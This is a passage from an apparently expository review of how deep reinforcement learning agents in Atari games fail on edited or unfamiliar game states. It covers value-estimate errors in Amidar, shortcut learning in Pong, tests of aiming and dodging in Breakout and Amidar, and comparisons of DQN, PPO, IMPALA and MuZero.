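- shifted one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its usual path;
- added one vertical segment at a random place;
- prefilled between one and four segments that did not touch each other;
- moved the player to a random free tile, with at least one tile between it and any enemy.

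All of these produce unreachable states. For comparison, they also tested the agent in the off-policy states described earlier. These came from human starts, agent swaps and random actions, with lead-ins of up to 900 steps. For the swaps, five trained agents played the openings, and no agent took over from itself.

### Measuring reward and prediction together

Total accumulated reward (TAR) is what the agent collects from a state until the episode ends:

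$$\mathrm{TAR}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T \mid \text{start in } s\,\right]$$

In this formula, *r*₁ is the reward after the first action from *s*, and *T* is the number of actions until the episode ends.

Value estimate error (VEE) is the network's prediction minus the true value of the state under the agent's own policy:

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

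Here v̂(s) is the network's highest Q-value estimate in state *s*. A positive error means the agent predicted more reward than it got.

The invented numbers below show why one measure is not enough. Rewards are not discounted, so a state's value is the total reward the agent collects from that state onward.

| Invented case | Predicted reward | TAR | VEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 60 | 60 | 0 |
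| 85 of the 88 segments already filled | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One segment prefilled, high prediction | 58 | 3 | 55 |
| One segment prefilled, low prediction | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The nearly finished board has only three segments left, so the agent can earn a reward of at most 3. On the board with one prefilled segment, a reward of 3 is very poor, but TAR is the same in both cases. VEE reveals the failure of the agent that expected 58, but not of an agent that plays just as badly and correctly expects 3. That agent has the same TAR and VEE as the one on the nearly finished board. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs to know how much reward the board offers, and Witty and colleagues trained extra agents to find out.

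The two measures also cover different stretches of the game. TAR counts every reward in full, while VEE uses discounted values. With a discount rate of 0.99, a reward 100 actions away counts for about 37% of its size, so VEE mostly concerns the near future.

### What the agent did on the edited boards

From the normal start, the baseline agent's errors were small and about equally split between positive and negative. Its reward dropped after the edits, most severely when segments were prefilled or the player was moved. In those two conditions the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost the game without covering any segments.

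Witty and colleagues plot the reward for each edit without giving the numbers, but they report that the network overestimated its reward in every off-policy and unreachable condition. Double Q-learning did not prevent this, probably because it corrects a bias in the training targets, and there are no training targets for a state the agent never visits.

Episodes were consistently shorter and errors consistently larger on the edited boards than in the off-policy tests. Some of the difference in length may arise because an off-policy episode includes a lead-in of up to 900 steps that the player has already survived. The difference in errors is more interesting because a human start changes the player's position and many of the filled segments together, whereas the mildest edit only fills one segment. The amount of change on the screen is therefore a poor guide to how badly the agent will do.

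Once the player stops moving, it could stay still until an enemy arrives. If the highest-valued action on an unfamiliar screen pushes the player against the edge of a line, the player doesn't move. The next screen differs only in the positions of the enemies, so the network may well pick the same action again.

Witty and colleagues also report that TAR and VEE were very strongly anti-correlated across the conditions. They take this to mean that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge a state's value. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if the network kept predicting about the same reward after an edit while the actual reward fell, the error would rise by definition. Their chart also divides each error by the reward in the same condition, so an error of 20 appears as 0.5 when the reward is 40 and as 5 when the reward is 4.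 The safer conclusion is that the network's predictions did not drop in line with its results.

### How far the edited boards lay from the training data

An agent could mishandle a prefilled board for two opposite reasons. Its network might fail to detect the filled segment and process the board as the ordinary one, or it might respond to the change so strongly that the board resembles nothing it trained on.

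To see which was happening, Witty and colleagues recorded the activations of the network's last layer, a list of numbers that represents the screen after all the earlier processing. Screens that the network treats alike get similar lists. They then measured the distance between the lists for test states and the lists for training states. The agent did worst on boards with prefilled segments or a moved player, and those boards lay farthest from the training data.

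This points to the unfamiliar-board explanation, and the agent's behaviour fits it. If the network had failed to distinguish the prefilled board from the ordinary one, the agent would probably have set off along its usual route. The high predictions also fit, because a DQN has no output for how familiar a screen is, and nothing in its training lowers its estimates on screens it has never seen.

The analysis doesn't show that distance caused the failures. It covers only five kinds of edit, and a network could represent a new board far from the old ones and still choose sensible actions. Some of the distance could also result from the failure, because an agent that stands still while the enemies keep moving soon creates combinations of player, enemies and empty segments that never came up in training. Separating these possibilities would require changing the activations directly and seeing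 whether the agent's play recovered.

### Agents trained on the altered boards

The extra agents served as controls for difficulty. Witty and colleagues trained one on each kind of edited game and expressed its average reward as a percentage of the baseline:

| Edit the control agent trained with | Reward, % of baseline |
|---|---|
| Segment added | 94 |
| Player moved | 90 |
| Segments prefilled | 77 |
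| Enemy shifted | 74 |
| Enemies removed | 14 |

Moving the player and prefilling segments did the most damage to the baseline agent. The same kind of network could learn to collect 90% and 77% of the usual reward on such boards, respectively, so the baseline agent's collapse was not due to their difficulty.

The 14% for removed enemies is surprising because removing enemies cannot make this version of Amidar harder. The enemies follow a timetable and ignore the player, and they affect the agent's reward only by ending the episode. Suppose someone records the baseline agent's moves in a normal game and replays them blindly after removing some enemies. The player follows the same path at the same times, covers the same segments and meets no additional enemies, so the replay earns at least 100% of the usual reward. A control agent that earned 14% had failed to learn the game, and its score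 does not measure how much reward was available.

A researcher who treated 14% as the most an agent could achieve in this condition would excuse almost any result from the baseline agent. If it had kept 40% of its normal reward after losing its enemies (an invented figure), it would seem to be playing nearly three times as well as an agent trained for the condition. The replay gives a better standard because it shows that the agent's old moves would still have worked. Any loss of reward after enemies disappear therefore comes from the agent choosing different moves. The missing enemies must have changed the network's output, but not in the way one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid enemies and otherwise fill the board.

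By the same argument, 77% is too low a standard for prefilled segments. An agent that blindly repeated its usual moves would lose at most one point for each prefilled segment, or four in all. The argument doesn't show whether 77% is also too low for the other edits, because a shifted enemy might cross the agent's old path and a moved player starts somewhere else.

Witty and colleagues do not explain the 14%. The number of different boards is probably not the cause, because there are only 30 ways to remove between one and four of the five enemies, and far more ways to prefill segments. A stationary player may survive much longer when few enemies are left, so early in training the agent's store of past moves could fill with long stretches in which nothing happens. The 14% could also come from a single bad training run.

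Bad runs are common enough to take seriously. For *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, trained ten agents for each combination of three methods and five Atari games and recorded 100 games from each agent. The study did not include Amidar or DQN. For one method on Q\*bert, the scores formed two clusters, and the mean of 2,425 was one of the least common scores. In Breakout, the scores of one set of agents covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, although the mean of 209 had a standard error of only about 3. Training several control agents without enemies would show whether the 14% was typical. The baseline agent's averages also need caution, because they could come from an agent that plays normally on some prefilled boards and freezes on the rest.

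### Random starts, smaller networks and longer training

Witty and colleagues then tried to train agents that would cope better. They used more data, more varied data and smaller models, which often reduce memorisation in ordinary machine learning.

More varied training data helped most. One agent began every training episode with 30 random actions and another with 50, before playing as usual. The agent with 50 beat the baseline in every condition, and it collected almost twice as much reward as the baseline from human starts and on all five kinds of edited board. With a shifted enemy, it came close to the control agent that had trained on that edit. Where the baseline had lost most of its reward, doubling what remained still left a large loss, for example by raising a tenth of the original reward to a fifth.

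Weltevrede and colleagues offer a reason why such training could help on boards that remain unreachable. They illustrate it with a small game in which the agent has to move to the centre of a cross. The game has four training levels, each with a different starting point and background colour. On the shortest routes, the colour always predicts the correct move, so an agent that trains only on those routes can learn the colour and ignore the position. A PPO agent solved all four levels and then failed on a new colour. When the agent also trains from the other positions, the same colour goes with several different moves, so it no longer reliably predicts the correct one. The fixed start in Amidar creates similar links between the clock, the enemies and the filled segments, and random opening moves weaken those links.

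More exploration can also hurt performance. In the four-room maze described earlier, Weltevrede and colleagues compared a DQN that explored at the start of each episode with one that kept exploring throughout training. The one that kept exploring tried more of the possible moves but did worse on new layouts, and its value estimates were less accurate. An agent that reaches new positions but doesn't then play well from them has little evidence of what those positions are worth. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore discarded the exploratory moves and trained the agent only on what it did afterwards.

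Random starts have also failed elsewhere. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments with generated mazes in which random starts and randomly repeated actions often did not stop agents from memorising levels.

Witty and colleagues tried three ways of shrinking the network: halving the number of filters in each convolutional layer, removing the last convolutional layer, and halving the fully connected layers, which combine the output of the image filters. Some of the smaller networks did better than the full-sized one on edited boards. Halving the fully connected layers gave the largest gain. Removing the last convolutional layer also helped, mainly when the edit concerned enemies.

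Later work makes it doubtful that network size itself was the problem. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger convolutional networks did better on new levels of their game. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) suggest that the location of the weights matters more. They discovered this through a programming mistake. A procedure meant to remove weights throughout a network removed nearly all of them from one fully connected layer, and the agent still played well. They then averaged each filter's output over the whole image before it reached that layer, which cut one network from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million. On a benchmark of 16 games with generated levels, their largest network of this kind scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest conventional one, with 35% fewer weights. The standard DQN has about 95% of its weights in the layer that follows the filters,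 so it makes sense that halving this part helped most in Amidar.

Longer training did not improve the agent's play on altered boards. Witty and colleagues saved copies of the baseline agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, before its training reward levelled off at around 50 million. The later copies earned more in the normal game than the earlier ones but did slightly worse on altered boards. Longer training is not quite the same as adding data in ordinary machine learning, because an agent that plays better visits different states, so its stored experience changes with its skill.

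The researchers also checked whether the more robust agents had learned better visual features. They froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps in a version where the enemies respond to the track around them instead of following the timetable. The agents with random starts did not consistently do well after retraining. In image recognition, networks that generalise better usually have features that transfer better, but that relationship did not hold here.

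### Other algorithms: PPO and MuZero

The Amidar agents all used some form of Q-learning, so another method might have produced a more robust agent. Druce and colleagues tested this possibility after similar edits had sharply lowered their own agent's score and they had concluded that its actions were unexplainable. They compared DQN with PPO and with MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves before acting. The tests covered several environments, including Amidar, Pong and the strategy game StarCraft II. All three algorithms performed well in the environments they had trained in, but badly after even subtle changes. Blüml and colleagues later found similar drops on 32 variations of 17 Atari games.

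The algorithms still differed. CoinRun, designed by Cobbe and colleagues, is a platform game in which the player crosses obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of a level. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on thousands and then face new ones. After training on 10,000 variants, PPO succeeded on 90% of the new ones and DQN on 80%. Cobbe and colleagues had found that PPO agents with a simple network overfitted noticeably even with 16,000 training levels.

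CartPole is a much simpler task, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Druce and colleagues tested the agents from a far wider range of starting positions than those used in training. PPO kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92% of the tests and DQN in 82%, with MuZero in between. Over 50 steps or fewer, MuZero was the best of the three. Its model predicted 50 steps ahead because longer predictions required too much computation.

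Druce and colleagues say the CoinRun result replicates a finding by the game's designers, Cobbe and colleagues, but the designers trained their agents with PPO and did not compare it with a value-based method. The nearest comparison is in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, the 16-game benchmark that Trumpp and colleagues used. PPO performed more consistently than Rainbow, an extended DQN, although Rainbow was clearly better in several games. Both were trained and tested on the full range of levels, so the comparison shows how quickly they learned, not how they coped with a restricted training set.

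The ten-point gap on CoinRun may also depend on how the agents picked their actions. Unlike a DQN, PPO gives each action a probability, and a tester can either draw actions at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Druce and colleagues do not say which they did. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained PPO agents both ways. On new CoinRun levels they averaged 5.72 when drawing actions and 3.57 when taking the most probable one, while purely random play scored 3.28. These agents were trained only briefly, and with longer training a PPO agent would probably put more probability on its top action, which would bring the two scores closer together.

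Computing costs kept them from running MuZero on anything more complicated than CartPole, but a DeepMind group had the means to do it. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each Procgen game, together with a Q-learning agent that had the same network and reused past experience in the same way. On new levels, MuZero scored 0.50 and the Q-learning agent scored 0.36, where 1 is the best possible score. When they also trained the Q-learning agent to predict five steps ahead, without using the predictions to plan its moves, its score rose to 0.45. Learning to predict the game thus accounted for about two-thirds of MuZero's advantage.

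## Testing whether agents aim, dodge and take cover

A drop in reward shows that an agent played worse on an edited board, but not which skill it lacked. People who watch trained agents often credit them with particular skills. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied agents trained with A3C, which adjusts the policy directly, as PPO does. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed, then mapped the results as heat maps called saliency maps. From videos of these maps, they concluded that their Space Invaders agent picked out individual aliens and aimed at them, and that their Breakout agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. *Graying the black box* (2016) had already described tunnel digging as a skill of a DQN, based on how the network's internal states clustered.

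Descriptions of agents as aiming, dodging or taking cover came from watching them play the ordinary game. To test one, a researcher predicts what an agent with the skill would do in an altered state, builds that state, and compares the agent's behaviour there with its behaviour in the unaltered game. The test is useful only if an agent acting from habit would behave differently from one with the skill.

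If the prediction fails, the agent may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not apply it on an unfamiliar screen. The researcher may also have described something the agent does in one place as a general ability.

### Taking cover in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, which fire back. Three shields above the ship block shots. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their agent's saliency maps often highlighted the area above the ship, and suggested that the agent might use this area to detect whether the ship was protected.

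In their 2019 Toybox paper, Tosch and colleagues tested whether an agent used the shields for cover. They removed two of the three and recorded where the ship spent its time. An agent that seeks cover should spend more time under the remaining shield than it did when it had three to choose from. For the middle shield, the prediction is

$$P(\text{ship in middle} \mid do(\text{only middle shield})) > P(\text{ship in middle} \mid do(\text{all three shields}))$$

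Tosch and colleagues ran the test for each shield in turn, and with no shields. The agent's preferred positions did not appear to change in any condition. They do not name the algorithm that trained this agent.

This is good evidence that the agent was not looking for a shield and moving under it. The shields may still have protected it in ordinary play, because an agent can learn to stand in a spot that happens to be covered. Tosch and colleagues also found that even an agent acting at random could do fairly well in their version of the game, so the trained agent may have had little need for cover and training may never have rewarded hiding.

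A later experiment shows that an agent can depend on the shields without using them as cover. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields one or three pixels to the right, which leaves almost as much shelter as before. A DQN's typical score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 after the one-pixel shift and to 475 after the three-pixel shift. PPO scored 1,406 on the original game, 1,533 after the smaller shift and 1,158 after the larger one, differences within the measurement uncertainty. The DQN clearly responded to the shields, but using them only as cover would not explain such a large drop in its score.

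### Aiming in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In a 2018 paper, Tosch and colleagues listed three things a competent agent should be able to do: return the ball whatever its launch angle, quickly hit a single remaining brick, and take advantage of a nearly finished tunnel. They tested two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. In the normal game, the agents averaged 407 and 777 points respectively, compared with 864 for clearing both levels. Each test gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play.

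The launch-angle test was largely a success. Neither agent could score when the ball started out horizontally, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. At every other angle, the agent with more training cleared the whole level in at least one of its 30 attempts. Its results varied widely, and it had more trouble with vertical launches. Sometimes it hit the ball with the exact centre of the paddle every time, which kept the ball going straight up and down the middle of the screen without making progress.

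Only a few of these launch angles occur in training, so an agent replaying a fixed series of paddle movements would have missed many of the balls. The result is therefore evidence that the agent had learned to track and return the ball. By contrast, Delfosse and colleagues later found that PPO agents lost performance under most of the edits they tried across 15 games. The Breakout agent had some relevant practice, because the ball travels at many angles after it bounces. Toybox's Breakout also includes some randomness, whereas Amidar plays out identically every time. This may partly explain why the Breakout agent coped so much better than the Amidar agents.

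Hitting a single remaining brick was harder. The researchers removed every brick except one, and repeated this for each brick in the wall. Any agent that keeps the ball in play will probably hit the brick eventually, so they looked for evidence of aiming in how quickly the agent hit it. The typical time ranged from about 20 steps for some bricks to 400 for others, with no obvious pattern. With more training, the agent hit many more of the bricks quickly, but the slowest ones still took about as long. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the agents may have memorised a sequence of actions, or learned only to keep the ball in play without aiming.

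The third test concerned tunnels. Once a player clears a whole column, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, removing many bricks quickly. Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a single column of a full wall, and repeated this with every brick in the wall as the one left. An agent that has learned to use tunnels should aim at the remaining brick wherever the column is, and do about as well on the left as on the right.

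Neither agent did. The one trained for 50 million steps cleared the brick quickly if it was in one central column. It took somewhat longer if the brick was in the next column to the left or in some upper-left positions, and much longer everywhere else. The agent with less training favoured the right side of the screen. Both sent the ball to predictable places whatever the state of the wall, and Tosch and colleagues rejected the claim that the agents exploit tunnels.

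Some of the edited walls could hardly arise in play. A player digs a tunnel from below, so the last brick in a column is normally the top one. An agent might fail when only the bottom brick remains between full columns because the screen is unfamiliar. But the agents were also slow when only the top brick was left, as in a real unfinished tunnel.

The result rules out a general ability to spot an unfinished tunnel and aim at it. An agent could still dig a tunnel in its favourite column and benefit from it, which is all that someone watching ordinary games would see. "The agent digs a tunnel" may therefore accurately describe its normal play, but it would be wrong to say that the agent looks for tunnels.

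The earlier claims about tunnelling also concerned DQN and A3C, and results for PPO may not carry over to them. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) changed the colour of Breakout's bricks and tested ten agents per algorithm. DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some points in training, while PPO agents and agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, were hardly affected. But two DQNs can also differ from each other. When Blüml and colleagues coloured all the bricks red, their DQN scored 144, compared with 123 in the original game.

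### Dodging in Amidar

Tosch and colleagues used an A2C agent to test whether players of Amidar learn to avoid enemies. It had trained against enemies that follow a fixed timetable. The researchers then tried it against enemies that obeyed one of four rules:

- the same timetable as in training;
- the movement rule that the original game is commonly believed to use, in which enemies reverse direction vertically or horizontally when they reach the edges of the board;
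- a random choice of direction at every junction;
- random turns until the player comes into view, followed by a chase.

An agent that watches the enemies and keeps away from them should cope with all four. The score from a normal start tests this only weakly, because the enemies begin far away and the agent can collect plenty of reward before any arrive. Tosch and colleagues therefore also started the enemies close to the player.

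To their surprise, the agent did well. When they watched it play, they saw that it was using up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies unharmed, at the beginning of the game. It had survived without having to steer away from anything. They then disabled the jump button and ran both versions again:

| Enemies' starting position | With jumps | Without jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the player | Early progress under every rule | Similar to the result with jumps |
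| Close to the player | Surprisingly good | Quick death, except with the timetable |

The jump button was a confound, a second possible cause of the agent's survival. The researchers needed all four combinations to show this. If they had disabled jumps only when the enemies were close, the agent's early death might have meant that it could not play at all without the button. That is unlikely, because from the normal start it performed similarly with and without jumps.

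Moving timetabled enemies closer has almost no effect because they snap back to their scheduled positions, so the exception for the timetable is not evidence of dodging either. If Tosch and colleagues had tested only the enemies from training, the agent would have appeared to pass, even without jumps.

They concluded that agents may have memorised enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. The test does show that something other than steering saved this agent when the enemies were close. When the agent jumps would show whether it was dodging in another way. If it uses its jumps at the start of every game, they helped here by luck. If it jumps early only when enemies are nearby, it avoids them by jumping, and the mistake was to assume that it would change direction instead. Counting its early jumps with near and distant enemies would settle this.

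Some of the starting positions may also have been impossible for any player to survive without jumping. A person or a search program could play from the same positions to check.

### An extra pellet and an upside-down formation

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, tested a variant of the DQN that they had designed to be easier to inspect. For each action, the network learns 20 reference points, which work like typical examples of situations, and each one has a fixed value *v* between −25 and 25. The network compares the current screen *s* with the reference points for action *a* and gives each a weight *w* according to how similar it is. The Q-value is the weighted average of their values:

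$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i^a(s)\, v_i$$

A second part of the network can turn a reference point back into a picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts, the pictures for high-valued actions showed yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that these were positions of Pac-Man that the network had memorised, each linked to an action that had worked there.

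If the agent has memorized its route, it should overlook a pellet it does not expect. To test this, researchers placed an extra pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent passed the pellet without eating it and kept making the same moves. At first it was also extremely confident in those moves, which suggests that the pellet barely changed its internal representation of the screen.

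In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left. This worked well against a triangular group of aliens, and the agent reached the next level. When the triangle was upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens.

The standard software gave Annasamy and Sycara no access to the game's variables, so they had to produce such states by playing the game themselves. The resulting positions are therefore off-policy but reachable. A player can leave one pellet uneaten or shoot the aliens in a different order, so nobody can excuse these failures by saying the positions never occur in the real game.

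The inverted formation is the more convincing of the two tests because an agent that cannot clear the aliens has failed at the game's main task, whereas a player can come back later for a skipped pellet. But both are hand-picked examples, and Annasamy and Sycara do not report how often the agent failed in similar positions. The agent had trained for only 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual amount, although it averaged 6,132 points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 2,251 for a Double DQN with the same training. Annasamy and Sycara also show one example of a Double DQN failing in Ms. Pac-Man, so the problem is not confined to their unusual design.

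Memorised positions don't fully explain the agent's play. Annasamy and Sycara tried to predict its moves by comparing each screen directly with the reconstructed pictures. Their best version matched the agent's choice 31% of the time, against about 11% for random guessing among nine actions. The match may be low because the pictures are poor reconstructions, but the network could also be using other information.

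### Choosing between two balls

In most of these tests, the agent could do well without the skill being tested, by surviving long enough or getting lucky. Beylier and colleagues avoided this problem by making agents choose. They trained A2C agents on two versions of Pong with two balls. In one, the second ball was a distraction that never earned a reward. In the other, the agent was rewarded each time its paddle hit the second ball, in addition to the usual rewards for the first.

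Twenty trained agents from each version then faced 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents trained with the distraction mostly went for the first ball, and agents rewarded for hitting the second ball mostly went for that one. Swapping the colours of the balls made no difference, so the agents were not simply chasing a particular colour. The two groups had trained on games that looked the same, so the difference in rewards probably caused their different choices. However, the agents trained with the distraction chose the worthless second ball in some trials.

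## Telling a learned shortcut from a harder task

Most tests on altered games report a score, and a lower score can have two causes. The agent may have learned a shortcut, a cue that works in the training game but fails when an incidental feature of that game changes, or the altered game may be harder. If an agent starts to lose at Pong when the ball moves twice as fast, this reveals little about what it had learned, because almost any player would find the faster game harder.

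### What to compare a lower score with

One way to rule out difficulty as the reason an agent does worse on an altered game is to make the game easier. Blüml and colleagues built their 2025 study on this idea. They call a variation a simplification if people do at least as well on it as on the original game.

A researcher can also argue from the rules of the game. Suppose observers credit an agent with a simple policy, such as keeping its paddle level with the ball. Call that policy π_rule and let V be the average score it earns. An edit is a good test of the description if

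$$V_{\text{edited}}(\pi_{\text{rule}}) \ge V_{\text{original}}(\pi_{\text{rule}})$$

If the agent's own score falls sharply after such an edit, the agent was not following that policy, at least on the edited screens. The earlier argument about replaying an Amidar agent's moves without enemies has the same form.

The other two references come from measurement. People can play both versions without practising the edited one, and new agents can train on the edited game from scratch. Delfosse and colleagues tried both on a small scale in their HackAtari paper. They trained PPO agents for 10 million frames and had at least three people play each game, with five minutes of testing on the original before the edited version. These are some of the average scores:

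| Game and edit | Agent trained on original: original → edited | Agent trained on edited game | People: original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops between shots | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
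| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

In the first three games, agents trained on the edited version scored about as well as agents normally do, and people did no worse than on the original. Greater difficulty therefore can't explain why the original agents' scores fell so much in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

Human players and newly trained agents give different results on Boxing and Kangaroo. People did worse at Boxing with one arm, so this edit is not a simplification by the human standard, yet a new agent could learn to win. In Kangaroo, people's scores rose fivefold, but the new agents scored zero. Without the points for punching monkeys, the main remaining goal is to reach the baby kangaroo at the top of the screen, and an agent that begins with random moves almost never gets there. When Delfosse and colleagues started the kangaroo on a randomly chosen floor,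 agents learned to reach the baby. The zero scores reflect how these agents explore, so they are no better a measure of difficulty than the poor control agent in Amidar was.

Even when a control agent succeeds, the trained agent's failure doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. Suppose an edit swaps the up and down controls. A new agent would learn the edited game as easily as the original, but an agent already trained on the original would fail even if it had used no shortcut. Comparing the agent with people helps to identify such cases because people also face the edit without retraining. The argument from the rules helps too, since "push up when the ball is above you" stops working once the controls are swapped.

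### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, staying at about the same height, so an agent could use the paddle to work out where the ball is. The paddle may also be easier for a network to detect early in training because it is much larger than the ball. Recordings of ordinary games can't show whether an agent uses the ball or the opponent's paddle.

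Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used two edits to the game to tell a learned shortcut from a harder task. One makes the opponent invisible but lets it play as usual. The other keeps the opponent still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. When the opponent was invisible, a PPO agent that scored highly in the ordinary game could not even catch the ball.

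Neither edit should stop a player that watches the ball from returning it. Hiding the opponent leaves the ball's path unchanged. A skilled player might want to see the opponent in order to aim away from it, so its score could fall a little, which makes the number of balls returned a better measure than the score. Freezing the opponent should, if anything, help the player, because the opponent can no longer follow the ball in both directions and has to set off from wherever it last hit the ball.

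Blüml and colleagues repeated the frozen-opponent test with agents trained for 200 million frames. They compare scores with a measure called performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{edited}} - R_{\text{edited}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play, which in Pong is about −20.6 in both versions. A value of −100% means the player does no better than random after the edit. The percentages below are calculated from the scores Blüml and colleagues report. Agents' scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. IMPALA learns a policy from many copies of the game running at once, and C51 is a variant of the DQN that predicts a range of possible rewards for each action.

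| Player | Original Pong | Opponent stops between shots | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| Human volunteers | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The volunteers' results in the last row are weak evidence that the edited game isn't harder. The volunteers and the DQN lost the edited game by similar margins. The volunteers' 55% gain looks large only because their starting score was so low. It amounts to three points, and their confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. The agents that trained on the edited game and reached 18.1 are much better evidence.

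With difficulty ruled out, two explanations for the drop remain. The agent may use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, as both research groups conclude. Or the unfamiliar combination of a moving ball and a stationary opponent might disrupt the network in some more general way, as a prefilled segment seemed to do in Amidar. Scores don't distinguish these explanations, but the position of the agent's paddle could. A researcher could keep the ball where it is, place the opponent's paddle at several heights, and see whether the agent's paddle follows. If the agent infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, its own paddle should be off by a predictable amount.

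The IMPALA result shows that training on ordinary Pong doesn't have to produce this weakness. IMPALA won by less than the DQN in the original game but kept winning after the edit.

### A winning shot that depends on the opponent

An agent can depend on its opponent in another way. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) reports that after a few million training steps a DQN perfects a "kill shot", always aiming at the upper or lower part of the board, where the built-in opponent cannot return the ball.

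To test how well this agent plays against other opponents, the researchers trained more DQN agents by self-play. In the Pool method, an agent plays against one of its five most recent copies, which are saved every 250,000 steps. In the Chainer method, each agent plays only against its predecessor until it averages 15 points over ten matches. The first opponent in the chain was the standard DQN.

The self-play agents easily beat the standard DQN, which had trained for 45 million steps. The seventh Chainer agent won by an average of 20 points, and a Pool agent trained for 25 million steps won by 20.4. In a separate test, new agents trained to beat the standard DQN reached the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps.

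These losses are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the frozen-opponent test, because replacing the built-in opponent with a better one makes Pong harder. Finding a shot that the opponent can't return is also the right strategy in the game the DQN trained on. The most telling result is the standard DQN's 18.2-point loss to a Pool agent trained for only half a million steps. An agent with so little training is unlikely to be a strong player in general, so the standard DQN probably lost because it could not handle an unfamiliar opponent.

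He and colleagues also checked what information about the ball each network contained. They took the 512 values from the network's last hidden layer and fitted a linear formula to predict where the ball would reach the agent's side. The formula explained 41% of the variation for the standard DQN, 55% for Pool and 57% for Chainer. The typical error was about 17 pixels for the standard DQN and 14 for Chainer, on a board 82 pixels high.

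The self-play agents represented the ball's path somewhat better, but the difference was small compared with the difference in their results. The standard DQN also had a good deal of information about where the ball was heading, so an agent with a shortcut does not necessarily ignore the ball completely. This method does not show whether the network uses that information when it chooses a move.

### Seventeen games and 32 variations

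Pong might be unusual, since few games contain such a convenient stand-in for what the player should watch. Blüml and colleagues therefore tested 32 variations of 17 games. Besides DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA, they included two newer versions of DQN, i-DQN and MDQN. They tested three trained agents per algorithm where available, and each condition was played 30 times.

Every algorithm's overall performance fell. IMPALA did best and stayed above the level of expert human players on average, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played. Some of the results are below, with the score on the original game first:

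| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player becomes a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Boxing, player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
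| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Scores often dropped, but in Star Gunner the DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stopped moving. The effects also differed between algorithms on the same game. In Amidar, i-DQN kept most of its score when the player became a paint roller (666 to 529) but lost nearly all of it when the enemies became pigs (666 to 70). PPO showed the opposite pattern, and its score rose to 1,313 with the pigs.

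Freeway is a similar example of why an algorithm shouldn't be judged by one edit. Two of its variations stop all the cars, but leave them in different places. PPO scored 31 on the original game, 39 on one of these variations and 8 on the other. IMPALA scored 33, 11 and 35 on the same three versions. Testing only one variation would have led to the wrong conclusion about which agent copes better with stationary traffic.

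IMPALA's result of 35 also shows that an agent that sees only the screen can play the second variation well after training on the ordinary game, so PPO's failure there wasn't inevitable.

### Whether random training prevents shortcuts

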